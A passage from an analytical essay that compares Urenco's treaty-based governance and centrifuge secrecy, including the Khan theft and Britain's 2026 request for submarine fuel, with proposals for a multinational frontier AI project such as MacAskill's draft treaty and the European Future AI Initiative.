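Unanimity gave the Netherlands, the smallest partner, real influence, but using the veto outright would have put the partnership at risk. Bannink writes that threats to end the treaty became a way of forcing decisions, and gives the Brazil affair as an example. No member had the right to leave before the 1980s, but each would eventually have it, and all three needed one another's cooperation to expand. The Netherlands therefore had more to gain by bargaining over the conditions of the sale to Brazil than by blocking it.

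### From surplus capacity to a third of the market

When Urenco's commercial plants opened, world demand for enrichment was only half of capacity, and utilities were building far fewer reactors than the founders had expected. The Dutch industrial shareholders had already lost faith and announced in 1976 that they would stop investing. The Dutch state took over the cost of expansion, and the companies' share of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland eventually fell from 45 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

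Urenco did not make a profit until 1983. The Netherlands invested 1.2 billion guilders in it between 1970 and 1983, and West Germany contributed 1.16 billion marks between 1970 and 1992. Private owners would probably not have waited that long, so Urenco is weak evidence that a multinational technology company can succeed without governments that are willing to wait for a profit.

Urenco's main advantage was that its centrifuges used little electricity, which let it undercut the ageing diffusion plants. The United States planned to replace its old plants with laser enrichment, but the plan failed, and Urenco took over much of the market the United States had supplied. By Bannink's figures, Urenco's share of world enrichment rose from 7 per cent in 1985 to 19 per cent in 2004 and about 32 per cent in 2019, second only to Russia's.

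Urenco's capacity grew from about 460 tonnes a year in early 1980 (Hansard, 1980) to 16,900 tonnes at the end of 2012 (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). By then it had opened a fourth plant, in Eunice, New Mexico. Demand fell after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, and Urenco's order book shrank from more than €21 billion in 2010 to €10.6 billion in 2019.

Urenco has since recovered. It reported a record order book of €21.3 billion at the end of 2025, with revenue of €2.1 billion and a net profit of €248.5 million for the year (Urenco, 2026). The company is adding about 2,500 tonnes of enrichment capacity at Almelo, Gronau and Eunice. Almelo accounts for 1,500 tonnes of this and should reach about 6,600 tonnes in 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). Eunice had about 4,650 tonnes in April 2026, according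 to the panel's *Urenco USA is halfway through its planned expansion* (2026).

The British and Dutch governments each still own a third of Urenco, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest. In 2013 the Dutch government said it wanted to sell, partly because Britain did too. The plan had stalled by 2016 because the owners wanted to keep control over sensitive technology after selling the company.

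In November 2026, Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) reported that the German government was willing to pay €4 billion for the utilities' one-third stake in Urenco. The government wants to secure European control of the company, according to government sources cited in *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026). If the purchase goes ahead, the three governments that supervise Urenco will also own all of it.

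## How Urenco shares, guards and exports its centrifuge technology

The Almelo partners spent much of 1978 bargaining over how Brazil would store plutonium it had not yet extracted. By then, Pakistan already had detailed knowledge of their centrifuges, which was more useful to a weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, had brought it home at the end of 1975.

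### The Khan theft

In 1972 Khan joined an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that did centrifuge work for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch shareholder in Urenco. He had clearance for only a limited part of this work, but in the autumn of 1974 the laboratory sent him to Almelo for about two weeks to help translate secret German documents. A suspicious colleague warned the laboratory, which moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. Two months later Khan left the Netherlands, and he went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme.

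A Dutch government inquiry reported to parliament in 1980 that Pakistan had probably gained essential centrifuge knowledge through Khan, but it could not establish exactly what he had taken. The security service vetted him, his employer chose his tasks and the Almelo plant let him in, but nobody made sure that his clearance matched his work.

Secret nuclear programmes outside Pakistan, in Libya and Iran, later used the technology Khan had stolen, according to Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* They write that Iraqi agents also stole centrifuge technology.

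### Did sharing the technology cause the leak?

The partnership made the theft more damaging. The three countries had begun pooling their designs in 1971, which is why Almelo had German documents for Khan to translate. If the Dutch had worked alone, he would have learned mainly about the Dutch centrifuge, which the partners rejected in 1973.

It is much less clear that the partnership made a theft more likely. Khan got access through a Dutch company after Dutch officials vetted him, and a purely national programme would also have needed subcontractors. Citizens also give away their own country's secrets. American as well as British scientists passed secrets of the wartime bomb project to the Soviet Union, and German engineers who had worked for a German centrifuge contractor helped Iraq in the late 1980s.

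The partners later tightened their rules. Since at least the mid-1990s they have had a common system for protecting data, backed by national police and counterintelligence services, according to Hibbs and Rengifo. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, printed in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), sets out detailed rules:

- Anyone who handles information graded confidential or above needs authorisation from a national security agency and a reason to know it.
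- Citizens of countries outside the partnership cannot see such information unless the member governments agree unanimously.
- Foreign visitors to restricted areas need written accreditation that states how much they may see.
- If an agency suspects a leak, it must promptly tell the other governments, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent another.

These rules would have made Khan's visit to Almelo much harder, but the nationality rule would not have stopped the German engineers. Prosecution is also still left to individual countries. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because the summons had not been properly served. Under the Cardiff treaty, other members can give the prosecuting country information but cannot bring the case themselves.

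### Three treaties that widened access

Despite this history, the Almelo governments gradually let other countries use their centrifuges, with a new treaty each time.

| Treaty | Signed | Governments | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 24 July 1992 | Britain, Germany, Netherlands, United States | Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico |
| Cardiff | 12 July 2005 | Britain, Germany, Netherlands, France | Joint ownership of the technology with the French company Areva, and a new French plant |
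| Paris | 24 February 2011 | The four Cardiff governments and the United States | More American plants using the jointly owned technology |

The Treaty of Cardiff changed these arrangements the most. By 2005 France wanted to replace its diffusion plant with centrifuges. Areva, now Orano, bought half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which took over Urenco's centrifuge designs, research and manufacturing. Urenco kept the other half. France gained a share in technology that its neighbours had developed without it, outside Euratom.

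Urenco and Areva continued to compete in selling enrichment. To protect that competition, the European Commission barred them from giving ETC's managers any commercial data, Hibbs and Rengifo report. ETC owns the inventions from its research, whereas all of Intelsat's members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts.

A Quadripartite Committee of the four governments supervises ETC. Like the Joint Committee under Almelo, it gives each government one vote and decides unanimously. Any transfer of centrifuge technology outside the four countries needs its approval, as does any change in who controls ETC. No government can leave the treaty before 2036, and one that left would still be bound by its duties of secrecy and peaceful use, as under Almelo.

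France also accepted limits on its use of the centrifuges. A side letter printed in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake samenwerking op het gebied van ultracentrifugetechnologie* (2005) restricts French plants with these centrifuges to uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235. The treaty also requires these plants to stay under IAEA safeguards. This was a concession, because France had nuclear weapons and was therefore under no general duty to accept such inspection.

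The Dutch parliament examined the arrangement most closely. Hibbs and Rengifo describe two years of debate there and quick ratification in Britain and Germany. Some of that debate must have come before the signing, because the treaty took effect less than a year afterwards.

The Paris treaty took effect on 31 January 2012. Its preamble, reproduced in the Laka Foundation's *Treaty of Paris (2011)* (2011), leaves the Washington treaty in force for the Eunice plant. Areva wanted the new treaty for an American plant of its own, but had not begun building it by late 2013.

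### How a customer can run a machine it may not understand

These treaties rely on black-box supply, in which the user receives working equipment but no access to its design. ETC designs and makes the centrifuges. The plant's operator runs them and sells the enriched uranium, but does not learn how to build them. In principle, every plant in Europe and the United States that uses ETC's centrifuges works this way.

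The restriction applies even to ETC's owners. Under the Cardiff treaty, owning shares in ETC, directly or indirectly, must not give anyone access to its classified information. Urenco spent more than 30 years developing this technology and still owns half of ETC, but it operates its own plants as black boxes. The closest AI equivalent would be a company whose shareholders could use its models but not copy the weights.

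A plant in a country outside the partnership requires several approvals:

1. The four governments must agree unanimously on the transfer of the technology and on any licence to use it.
2. They can jointly negotiate a treaty with the host country that sets conditions, as they did with the United States in Paris.
3. If Urenco is to own the plant, the three Almelo governments must also agree through their Joint Committee.
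4. The host country's own nuclear regulator must license the plant.

The last step is a problem for regulators, who cannot easily judge the safety of a machine they know nothing about. Hibbs and Rengifo call the result "gray" areas in the black box. A few people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Urenco's American subsidiary have received some classified design information under formal agreements. People who assemble centrifuges for installation also need to know part of the design. Each exception is small, but Khan's case shows how much one person with limited clearance can learn.

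Keeping the design secret also does not control what a plant produces, so the governments need separate rules for that. For example, Urenco's German plant may not deliver uranium enriched above 5 per cent, according to a government answer in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026). IAEA inspectors check the use of nuclear material at all four Urenco sites.

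ETC's governments could keep power over its customers by controlling the supply of new centrifuges, but the Cardiff treaty limits this for ETC's two owners, Urenco and Orano. Both are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need for their enrichment business. The Netherlands therefore cannot use the treaty to slow down a French competitor by withholding machines. The treaty gives no such guarantee to countries outside the partnership.

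### The 2013 plan to sell the company

If owning shares gives no access to secrets, governments could in theory sell a company like Urenco to almost anyone. In 2013 all of its owners were willing to sell. Britain wanted to reduce its national debt, and the German utilities had less use for an enrichment company after their government decided to phase out nuclear power. The Netherlands had preferred to keep its shares but agreed in May to sell them, provided the sale protected non-proliferation, nuclear safety and security of supply. Dutch officials expected a better price if all the owners sold together, because the buyer would then control the company.

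The press named possible buyers from Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Joint Committee had to approve any sale unanimously, but the Dutch government wanted further protection after the sale. It proposed that the Almelo governments should be able to:

- approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and take away its voting rights;
- oversee new enrichment contracts and the disposal of radioactive waste;
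- dismiss directors who put security, safety or supply at risk;
- veto later share sales and changes to the company's structure.

Potential buyers and the other owners objected that nobody would want the shares on these terms. The objection was reasonable, since a buyer would have paid for control of the company while three governments could still overrule the buyer on contracts, directors and its own votes.

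Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because governments protected the secrets and new shareholders would have no seat on either committee. Their reasoning is convincing on the fear that a buyer might learn how to build centrifuges, but less so on the fear that private owners would press for riskier contracts or weaker supervision, which was closer to what the Dutch conditions addressed. Hibbs and Rengifo themselves suggested a new agreement spelling out the governments' rights in more detail.

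In 2020, years after the plan had stalled, members of the Dutch liberal party D66 asked in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, what new public safeguards had justified treating the state's stake as temporary by 2013. They also asked what formal power the German government had over the two utilities that held the German shares, a question that became more important in 2026.

### Britain asks for submarine fuel

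On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish a supply of reactor fuel for defence. Britain's nuclear submarines run on uranium enriched to weapons grade. A military plant at Capenhurst produced highly enriched uranium from 1955 to 1962, and since then the United States has been Britain's only source.

The United States has not made highly enriched uranium since 1992 and no longer has a plant that can. It fuels its naval reactors from old stocks and has ordered a pilot plant to prepare for new production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* links the British request to doubts about future American supplies.

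Britain had first announced in November 2024 that it was exploring a fuel cycle for defence reactors. In the UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), it promised that the fuel cycle would comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with Britain's voluntary moratorium, in place since 1995, on making fissile material for weapons. Making submarine fuel does not breach that moratorium, but because the fuel is weapons-grade, Britain would need a way to show other countries that none of it was going into bombs.

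Urenco confirmed in August that the request concerned its Capenhurst site, according to *Deutscher Urananreicherer* (Wyputta, 2026). It remains unclear whether Britain would use Urenco's plant or build a separate one at the site. The International Panel on Fissile Materials considers a separate plant more practical, and the treaties place fewer restrictions on it.

| Treaty provision | Military fuel from Urenco's plant | Military fuel from a separate British plant |
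|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Article VI: no weapons-grade uranium for weapons | Permits submarine fuel | Does not cover a plant outside the joint companies |
| Almelo, Article VII: safeguards | The plant stays under safeguards, but Britain could withdraw military material from them | Does not apply |
| Almelo, Article III: no enrichment outside the partnership | Not an issue | Bans only commercial enrichment |
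| Cardiff, Article II: guaranteed supply of centrifuges | Covers Urenco's own needs | Does not apply |

The ban in Article VI depends on both the uranium's enrichment and its purpose, and the treaty does not mention submarine reactors. The article's promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons does not restrict Britain's own programme.

Britain has more freedom than the countries that joined later. France accepted an enrichment limit in 2005, and the partners set conditions for the American plant by treaty. Urenco (2017) described the plant as enriching uranium for civil power under the Treaty of Washington.

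Article IX of the Cardiff treaty could still cause difficulty if Britain tried to build its own centrifuges from ETC's designs. It forbids the four governments to use information they receive under the treaty for anything except the ETC partnership, unless they agree otherwise. The restriction would matter much less if ETC supplied finished machines, because the British government would not need the designs.

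### How the partners could still refuse

Neither treaty committee has an explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member country. But a British military plant would need a supplier, and ETC's owners could vote not to supply it. Refusing would not breach the treaty, because its supply guarantee would not cover a military plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials argues that the Netherlands, Germany and France could each block the supply by telling their representatives to vote against it.

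This power is probably unequal. The French state controls Orano, which owns half of ETC, so France could at least deadlock a vote. The Dutch state owns only a third of Urenco, which owns the other half of ETC. Whether that third is enough to block a decision depends on company rules that the treaties do not contain. Germany's position is the weakest because two private utilities hold the German shares, and the government cannot simply tell them how to vote.

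France is also the least likely to object to British submarine fuel, because its own plant, which uses ETC centrifuges, already supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors. An objection would draw attention to this practice, though French naval fuel is far below weapons grade.

Using company votes would also make the decision harder for outsiders to follow. Governments would probably decide among themselves, but the outcome would formally be an internal company matter, and parliaments might never see the reasons for it.

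### The Dutch say yes

On the day of Urenco's announcement, the Dutch foreign minister told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026) that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence. He wrote that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, that its involvement was compatible with international law, and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

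The claim that Britain reserved this right fits the Almelo treaty, which does not rule out British military use. But the letter cites no document, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials could not tell whether anyone had recorded the reservation at the time. The claim that Urenco must cooperate is harder to support. The treaty requires the companies to try to meet enrichment orders from the three countries, and this duty might cover supplying fuel from Urenco's own plant. It does not clearly require them to help build a separate military plant.

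Because the government described cooperation as an obligation, it also did not have to defend it as a choice. A memo accompanying the letter said that further details had to remain secret, and the government gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval. The Netherlands supported the request in 2026 without announcing any conditions, whereas in 1978 it had used its position to win conditions on the Brazilian contract.

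The decision was also in tension with earlier assurances. In December 2019 the government told the Tweede Kamer that contracts were a matter for Urenco's board and the state, as shareholder, could not see them. A later letter to the Tweede Kamer described a system meant to guarantee that the uranium would have a civil end use. An owner government's request for military fuel could hardly be treated as ordinary business.

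### Germany's silence and its €4 billion plan

Germany had said little about its role in Urenco even before the request. In March 2026 the government told the Bundestag that it supervised Urenco on non-proliferation jointly with its partners but left business decisions to the company. When members asked about plans in Britain for civil fuel enriched to higher levels, it referred them to British government and Urenco websites.

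By July the German government had made no public statement on the submarine fuel. It may still have been deciding, or it may have wanted to avoid a public argument. Silence was also easier because the government owned no Urenco shares and so did not have to explain how it would vote.

That may soon change if the government buys the utilities' shares. The plan emerged in a Bundestag budget session on 12 November 2026, according to *Militärische Interessen* (2026), published by the anti-nuclear campaign site umweltFAIRaendern. The site said the purchase apparently had nothing to do with energy policy. A news report, *Bericht* (2026), said the motive was apparently geostrategic, and taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) said the government probably wanted Urenco for military purposes too.

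According to *Atomare Rüstung* (Wyputta, 2026), Mona Neubaur, the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, said the reports left her stunned. Her ministry supervises the safety of Urenco's plant at Gronau. She objected to spending so much money while supporting a shift in the company from energy to military uses. *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026) reported that Roderich Kiesewetter, a conservative politician who works on foreign and defence policy, welcomed the plan.

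If Germany bought the shares, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Almelo treaty would still forbid it to make nuclear weapons. The critics may be right about the motive, but the government also has a plausible reason to want European control of Urenco, whose order book grew 28 per cent in six months to €27.3 billion at the end of June, according to the company's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026).

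The purchase would affect the British request more immediately. Germany would become a shareholder with a direct say in how Urenco votes at ETC, so it could no longer leave the matter to two utilities. It could then seek conditions on the military plant, such as proof that no fuel goes into weapons, or help Britain get its centrifuges.

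## Proposals and first attempts at a multinational frontier AI developer

Germany can increase its control over Urenco by buying out two utilities. No Western government has comparable control over frontier AI. In late 2026 private American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, control the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The United States would have to gain control of these models by purchase, contract or law before it could offer its allies a share of the votes over them.

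American politicians have argued about public stakes in technology companies since August 2025, when the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders thought taxpayers deserved a return on the subsidies Intel had received, while Senator Rand Paul called the deal a step towards socialism. The stake brought little control, because the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A similar stake in an AI company might earn money, but it would give the government almost no power to share with its allies.

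### Why Forethought chose Intelsat

Proposals for an international AI project have often taken the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. In March 2025 Forethought argued for adding Intelsat, because people would probably use AGI, like communications satellites, mainly for commercial purposes. Intelsat had also largely achieved its founders' aims, keeping a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade while the Soviet network remained tiny.

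In this view, a joint AI project would give the United States better access to allied talent and resources and make American AI development more legitimate abroad. U.S. allies would gain access to the most advanced systems and some influence over their development. Forethought claims only that Intelsat should be among the models people consider, not that a joint project is the best way to govern AGI.

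It also acknowledges that satellites and AI differ. AGI would have more important military uses, and the United States relies on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This reliance would give the allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964.

Governments are also less involved in AI than they were in satellites, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Congress created COMSAT before any company was selling satellite services, so there was no established business to take over. An AI project would have to deal with companies that already have investors, customers and models.

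### MacAskill's design

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill turned the idea into a plain-English draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He describes it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

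The project would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the "Five Eyes" arrangement. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because they are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese membership more likely. France is not among the founders.

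Other governments and very large companies could buy shares and join later. All members would need the project's permission to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. They would also have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could change the threshold as techniques improved.

Countries that stayed outside the project but kept to the limit would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted use of its models, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

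The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models, but the companies' engineers would still be the ones who knew how to build them.

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize everything once AGI existed, so the design includes physical obstacles to this. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

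As with Intelsat, the first terms would be temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Working through the votes

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Later members and companies could buy another 23 per cent in stages, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone.

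Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which values the AI should follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

The two-thirds vote is a weaker check than it looks because neither companies' shares nor unsold shares would carry votes. The American share of the votes therefore depends on how much of the remaining equity governments hold. The proposal also leaves unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would carry votes. The table assumes that the two-thirds requirement applies only to shares whose holders can vote.

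| Who can vote | Equity with votes | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders and governments that have bought all 23 per cent | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |

At the start, when only the founders would have shares, the United States could pass the two-thirds test alone. It could keep doing so until other countries held more than 11 points of voting equity, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. If companies bought most of the shares on offer, other countries might never hold that much.

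The separate agreement of the founders would then be the real check. A two-thirds majority of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block a major decision. Four of the partners are Five Eyes countries and the other four are chip-making countries. Either group could therefore block a major decision by voting together, and the United States would always need at least one partner from each.

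The partners could block the United States on these matters but not overrule it, because even if every share carried a vote, they would have only 48 per cent between them. Intelsat's members were in a similar position under the interim terms.

The draft treaty, however, omits the founders' test. Major decisions, which in the draft include choosing the contractor and amending the treaty, require only a two-thirds vote. With only the founders voting, the United States could make all of these decisions alone. The omission may be an oversight in an unfinished document, but it removes the partners' main protection.

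Neither list of major decisions includes starting a training run, and it is unclear whether "deployment" covers using a model inside the project to help build its successor. A safety policy adopted by two-thirds of the votes would govern development, but under the first two rows of the table the United States could write that policy too.

Small founders could have a say in major decisions but no seat on the board. If the eight partners divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2 per cent, less than the 1 per cent of investment a country would need for a seat. Its consent would still count as much as Japan's when the founders voted on a major decision.

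### Why would the United States agree?

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to join a multinational project. Its partners would share the cost, and the project would get first access to the best chips. Skilled people at home and abroad might also be more willing to work for a joint project than for one that gave the United States sole control of AGI.

He also suggests that other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, as European governments did before the 1964 satellite talks. The coalition could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making equipment, close its markets to American AI or forbid its citizens to work on it. More extreme threats include cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

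He admits that many of these threats are implausible today. They would become more credible if leaders expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, because a country left out might then fear losing all its power. His example is algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year. American leaders who expected such an explosion would also see more to gain from the project.

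But MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something closer to electricity or the internet. The United States would then have less reason to join, which would make the project harder to establish, and the case for joining would depend more on sharing costs. He wants people to work out the details in advance partly because political opinion could change suddenly.

The United States would have to give up little, which makes agreement easier. It would keep a majority of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Its partners would therefore have to judge whether a veto over some decisions was worth contributing money and promising not to build rival models.

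### Projects without the United States

Other proposals exclude the leading country. An Oxford blueprint from November 2025 calls for "bridge powers", countries behind the United States and China in AI, to pool their resources and develop advanced AI together. Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" want to follow the example of Airbus, which several European countries built up to compete with American aircraft manufacturers.

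MacAskill thinks an "Airbus for AGI" would be useful mainly as a threat. If AGI is still many years away, other democracies might have time to build their own capabilities and use them to bargain for a place in an American-led project. They could also buy as many chips as possible and refuse to use them outside a joint project. European governments had no credible threat of this kind when they negotiated over Intelsat in 1964.

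A "CERN for AI" would aim more at research than at sales. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has developed this idea in some detail. Its *Building CERN for AI* proposes a Joint Undertaking, a body the European Union can create to run research with outside partners. JET, the fusion project, had a similar legal form under the Euratom treaty. Membership would have several tiers, so the project could admit more countries without giving all of them access to sensitive technology.

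CFG wants all the researchers at one main site, which would avoid the scattering of Euratom's research centres. There would be one to five separate computing centres. Carefully screened private companies could contribute money and build products on the results, and like-minded countries outside the EU could take part.

CERN shows that many countries can run a laboratory together. It has 24 member states and researchers of more than 100 nationalities, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*. But CERN's members do not compete to sell what it discovers. A CERN for AI could have the same problem as Euratom's ORGEL reactor if its models became good enough to sell.

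### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven governments have begun a smaller project. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. Five of the seven were founders of Euratom, but only Germany and the Netherlands would also be founders of MacAskill's project.

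EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory based on open science, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Its founders want research that goes beyond large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. They have in mind projects that take too long for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. They also hope the laboratory will keep talented researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

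The first phase has more than €1 billion in funding. Private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years. The project is meant to strengthen European independence, but AMD, one of its founding funders, is an American chipmaker.

The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

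EFAI appears to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a "Frontier AI Initiative", which CFG expected to begin in the first quarter of 2026. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the initiative's funding, location and leadership were still undecided. If EFAI is the same project, it launched at least eight months late.

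The founders intend to make EFAI a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for digital projects run jointly by at least three EU countries. The Commission has promised to speed up approval. EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

The committee is advisory and has no vote, so it does not settle who will control the laboratory. The seven governments will need rules for dividing computing time and choosing projects when they disagree. They must also decide how much say the private partners get for their €800 million. Euratom's experience suggests that the members should settle these questions before national laboratories start competing for the money.

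The day after the launch, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight large European companies would work together on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. This appears to be a separate scheme.

### Is a billion euros enough?

EFAI's budget is far too small to match the work of the leading companies. CFG estimated that a CERN for AI would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, about thirty times the sum EFAI has announced. MacAskill projects that, if current trends continue, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

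The computing power is also modest. A hundred million GPU hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a year's allotment would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about a seventh of the amount at which MacAskill's treaty would require a country to ask permission.

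On these assumptions, EFAI could not reach the threshold even if it spent all five years of its computing time on one model. With chips three times as fast, it would need a little over two years of that time. A research laboratory would normally divide its computing time among many experiments, leaving much less for any single model.

The best reply is that EFAI does not have to train the largest models to be useful. Its founders want to find new methods, and small experiments can show which ones are promising. CFG argues that a non-profit laboratory can take risks that companies avoid because they are under pressure to release products. Private investors could then pay to scale up whatever worked. EFAI would not have to sell anything itself, which would make it more like JET than ORGEL.

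This plan is weakest after a breakthrough. CFG reports that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year, or about 12-fold in two years, and European investors might not be able to pay by then. Since EFAI favours open science, American companies could read its results and scale them up first, leaving Europe with little control over the AI it had helped to advance.

### Speed, secrecy and concentrated power

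Joint projects tend to be slow, and a slow AI developer could lose its lead. MacAskill also fears that a bureaucratic project might be worse at keeping AI under control. His design reduces the risk by hiring companies to do the work and letting the United States decide most questions, which speeds up the project but leaves other countries with less power.

European projects have no dominant member to play that role. CFG therefore recommends moving away from decisions by consensus, citing earlier European ventures as a warning. Euratom's experience supports this advice, because its members took so long over the American offer to collaborate on ORGEL that they lost it. Majority voting would be faster, but a government that often lost votes might stop paying.

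More members also mean more people and places from which secrets can leak. MacAskill accepts that a joint project could be harder to secure than a purely American one, but he expects government involvement to make it more secure than private companies are. Both judgements seem reasonable. The Five Eyes countries have long experience of sharing secrets, but four of his nine founders are outside the group, and the project would spread its data centres across several countries.

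CFG warned that a European laboratory's most valuable research would attract spies and need strong protection. Open publication makes theft unnecessary for most of EFAI's work, but its founders will have to decide whether any results are too sensitive to publish.

Critics also fear that one powerful project would be easier to abuse than several competing companies. MacAskill counts this among his main doubts, but argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, partly because each member would demand protection against the others. However, the protections in his design cover only some decisions, and the United States would hold most of the votes.

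Whether a multinational project would spread or concentrate power depends largely on the alternative. Even a limited allied veto would spread power more widely than an AGI project run by the US government alone, but a joint monopoly would concentrate power compared with competition between well-regulated companies. MacAskill tentatively prefers the joint project but is unsure that it would be better than well-regulated private development.

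A related objection is that an alliance of democracies might provoke China to race or even lead to conflict, while a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. MacAskill replies that the UN version is less feasible and could get stuck in the Security Council, as the Baruch Plan did. His plan invites China to join, but nine other countries would already have written the terms.

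### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Some critics object to the project's goal, and joint ownership would not make it acceptable to them. MacAskill's project would go beyond AGI and eventually build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the technology could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

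Governments can also restrict AI without building it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could supervise existing companies without owning them or hiring anyone to train a model.

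MacAskill responds to the case for a ban by arguing that a monopoly would make it possible to slow down. Companies and countries in a race have little reason to pause, but a project with no close rival could stop for months at a time to deal with dangers. The project's limit on training elsewhere would also require much of the same monitoring as a ban.

MacAskill acknowledges that the project's enormous training runs would bring AGI sooner, and says he would accept this in return for more control over when to stop. That is a good trade only if the project used its power to pause. Under his voting rules, the partners could refuse to deploy a finished model, but they could halt training against American wishes only by using the kill switches.

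## Votes, interim terms and operating control: what could carry over to AI

MacAskill's design takes three features from Intelsat: votes in proportion to investment, temporary first terms, and a company hired to do the work. Each suited satellites under conditions that may not hold for AI. Euratom and Urenco had quite different voting rules, so they offer a comparison for the first feature.

### Weighted votes or a veto for everyone

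The rules differ most in how much power they give the largest member.

| Rule | Can the largest member pass a decision alone? | Can it block one alone? | Can the others overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964, ordinary decisions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intelsat 1964, major decisions | No | Yes | No |
| Intelsat 1973, Board of Governors | No | No | Yes, if at most two other governors hold out |
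| Euratom research budget | No | No | Yes, if all the others except Luxembourg agree |
| Urenco's Joint Committee | No | Yes, like every member | No |
| MacAskill's design, ordinary decisions | Yes | Yes | No |
| MacAskill's design, major decisions | No | Yes | No |

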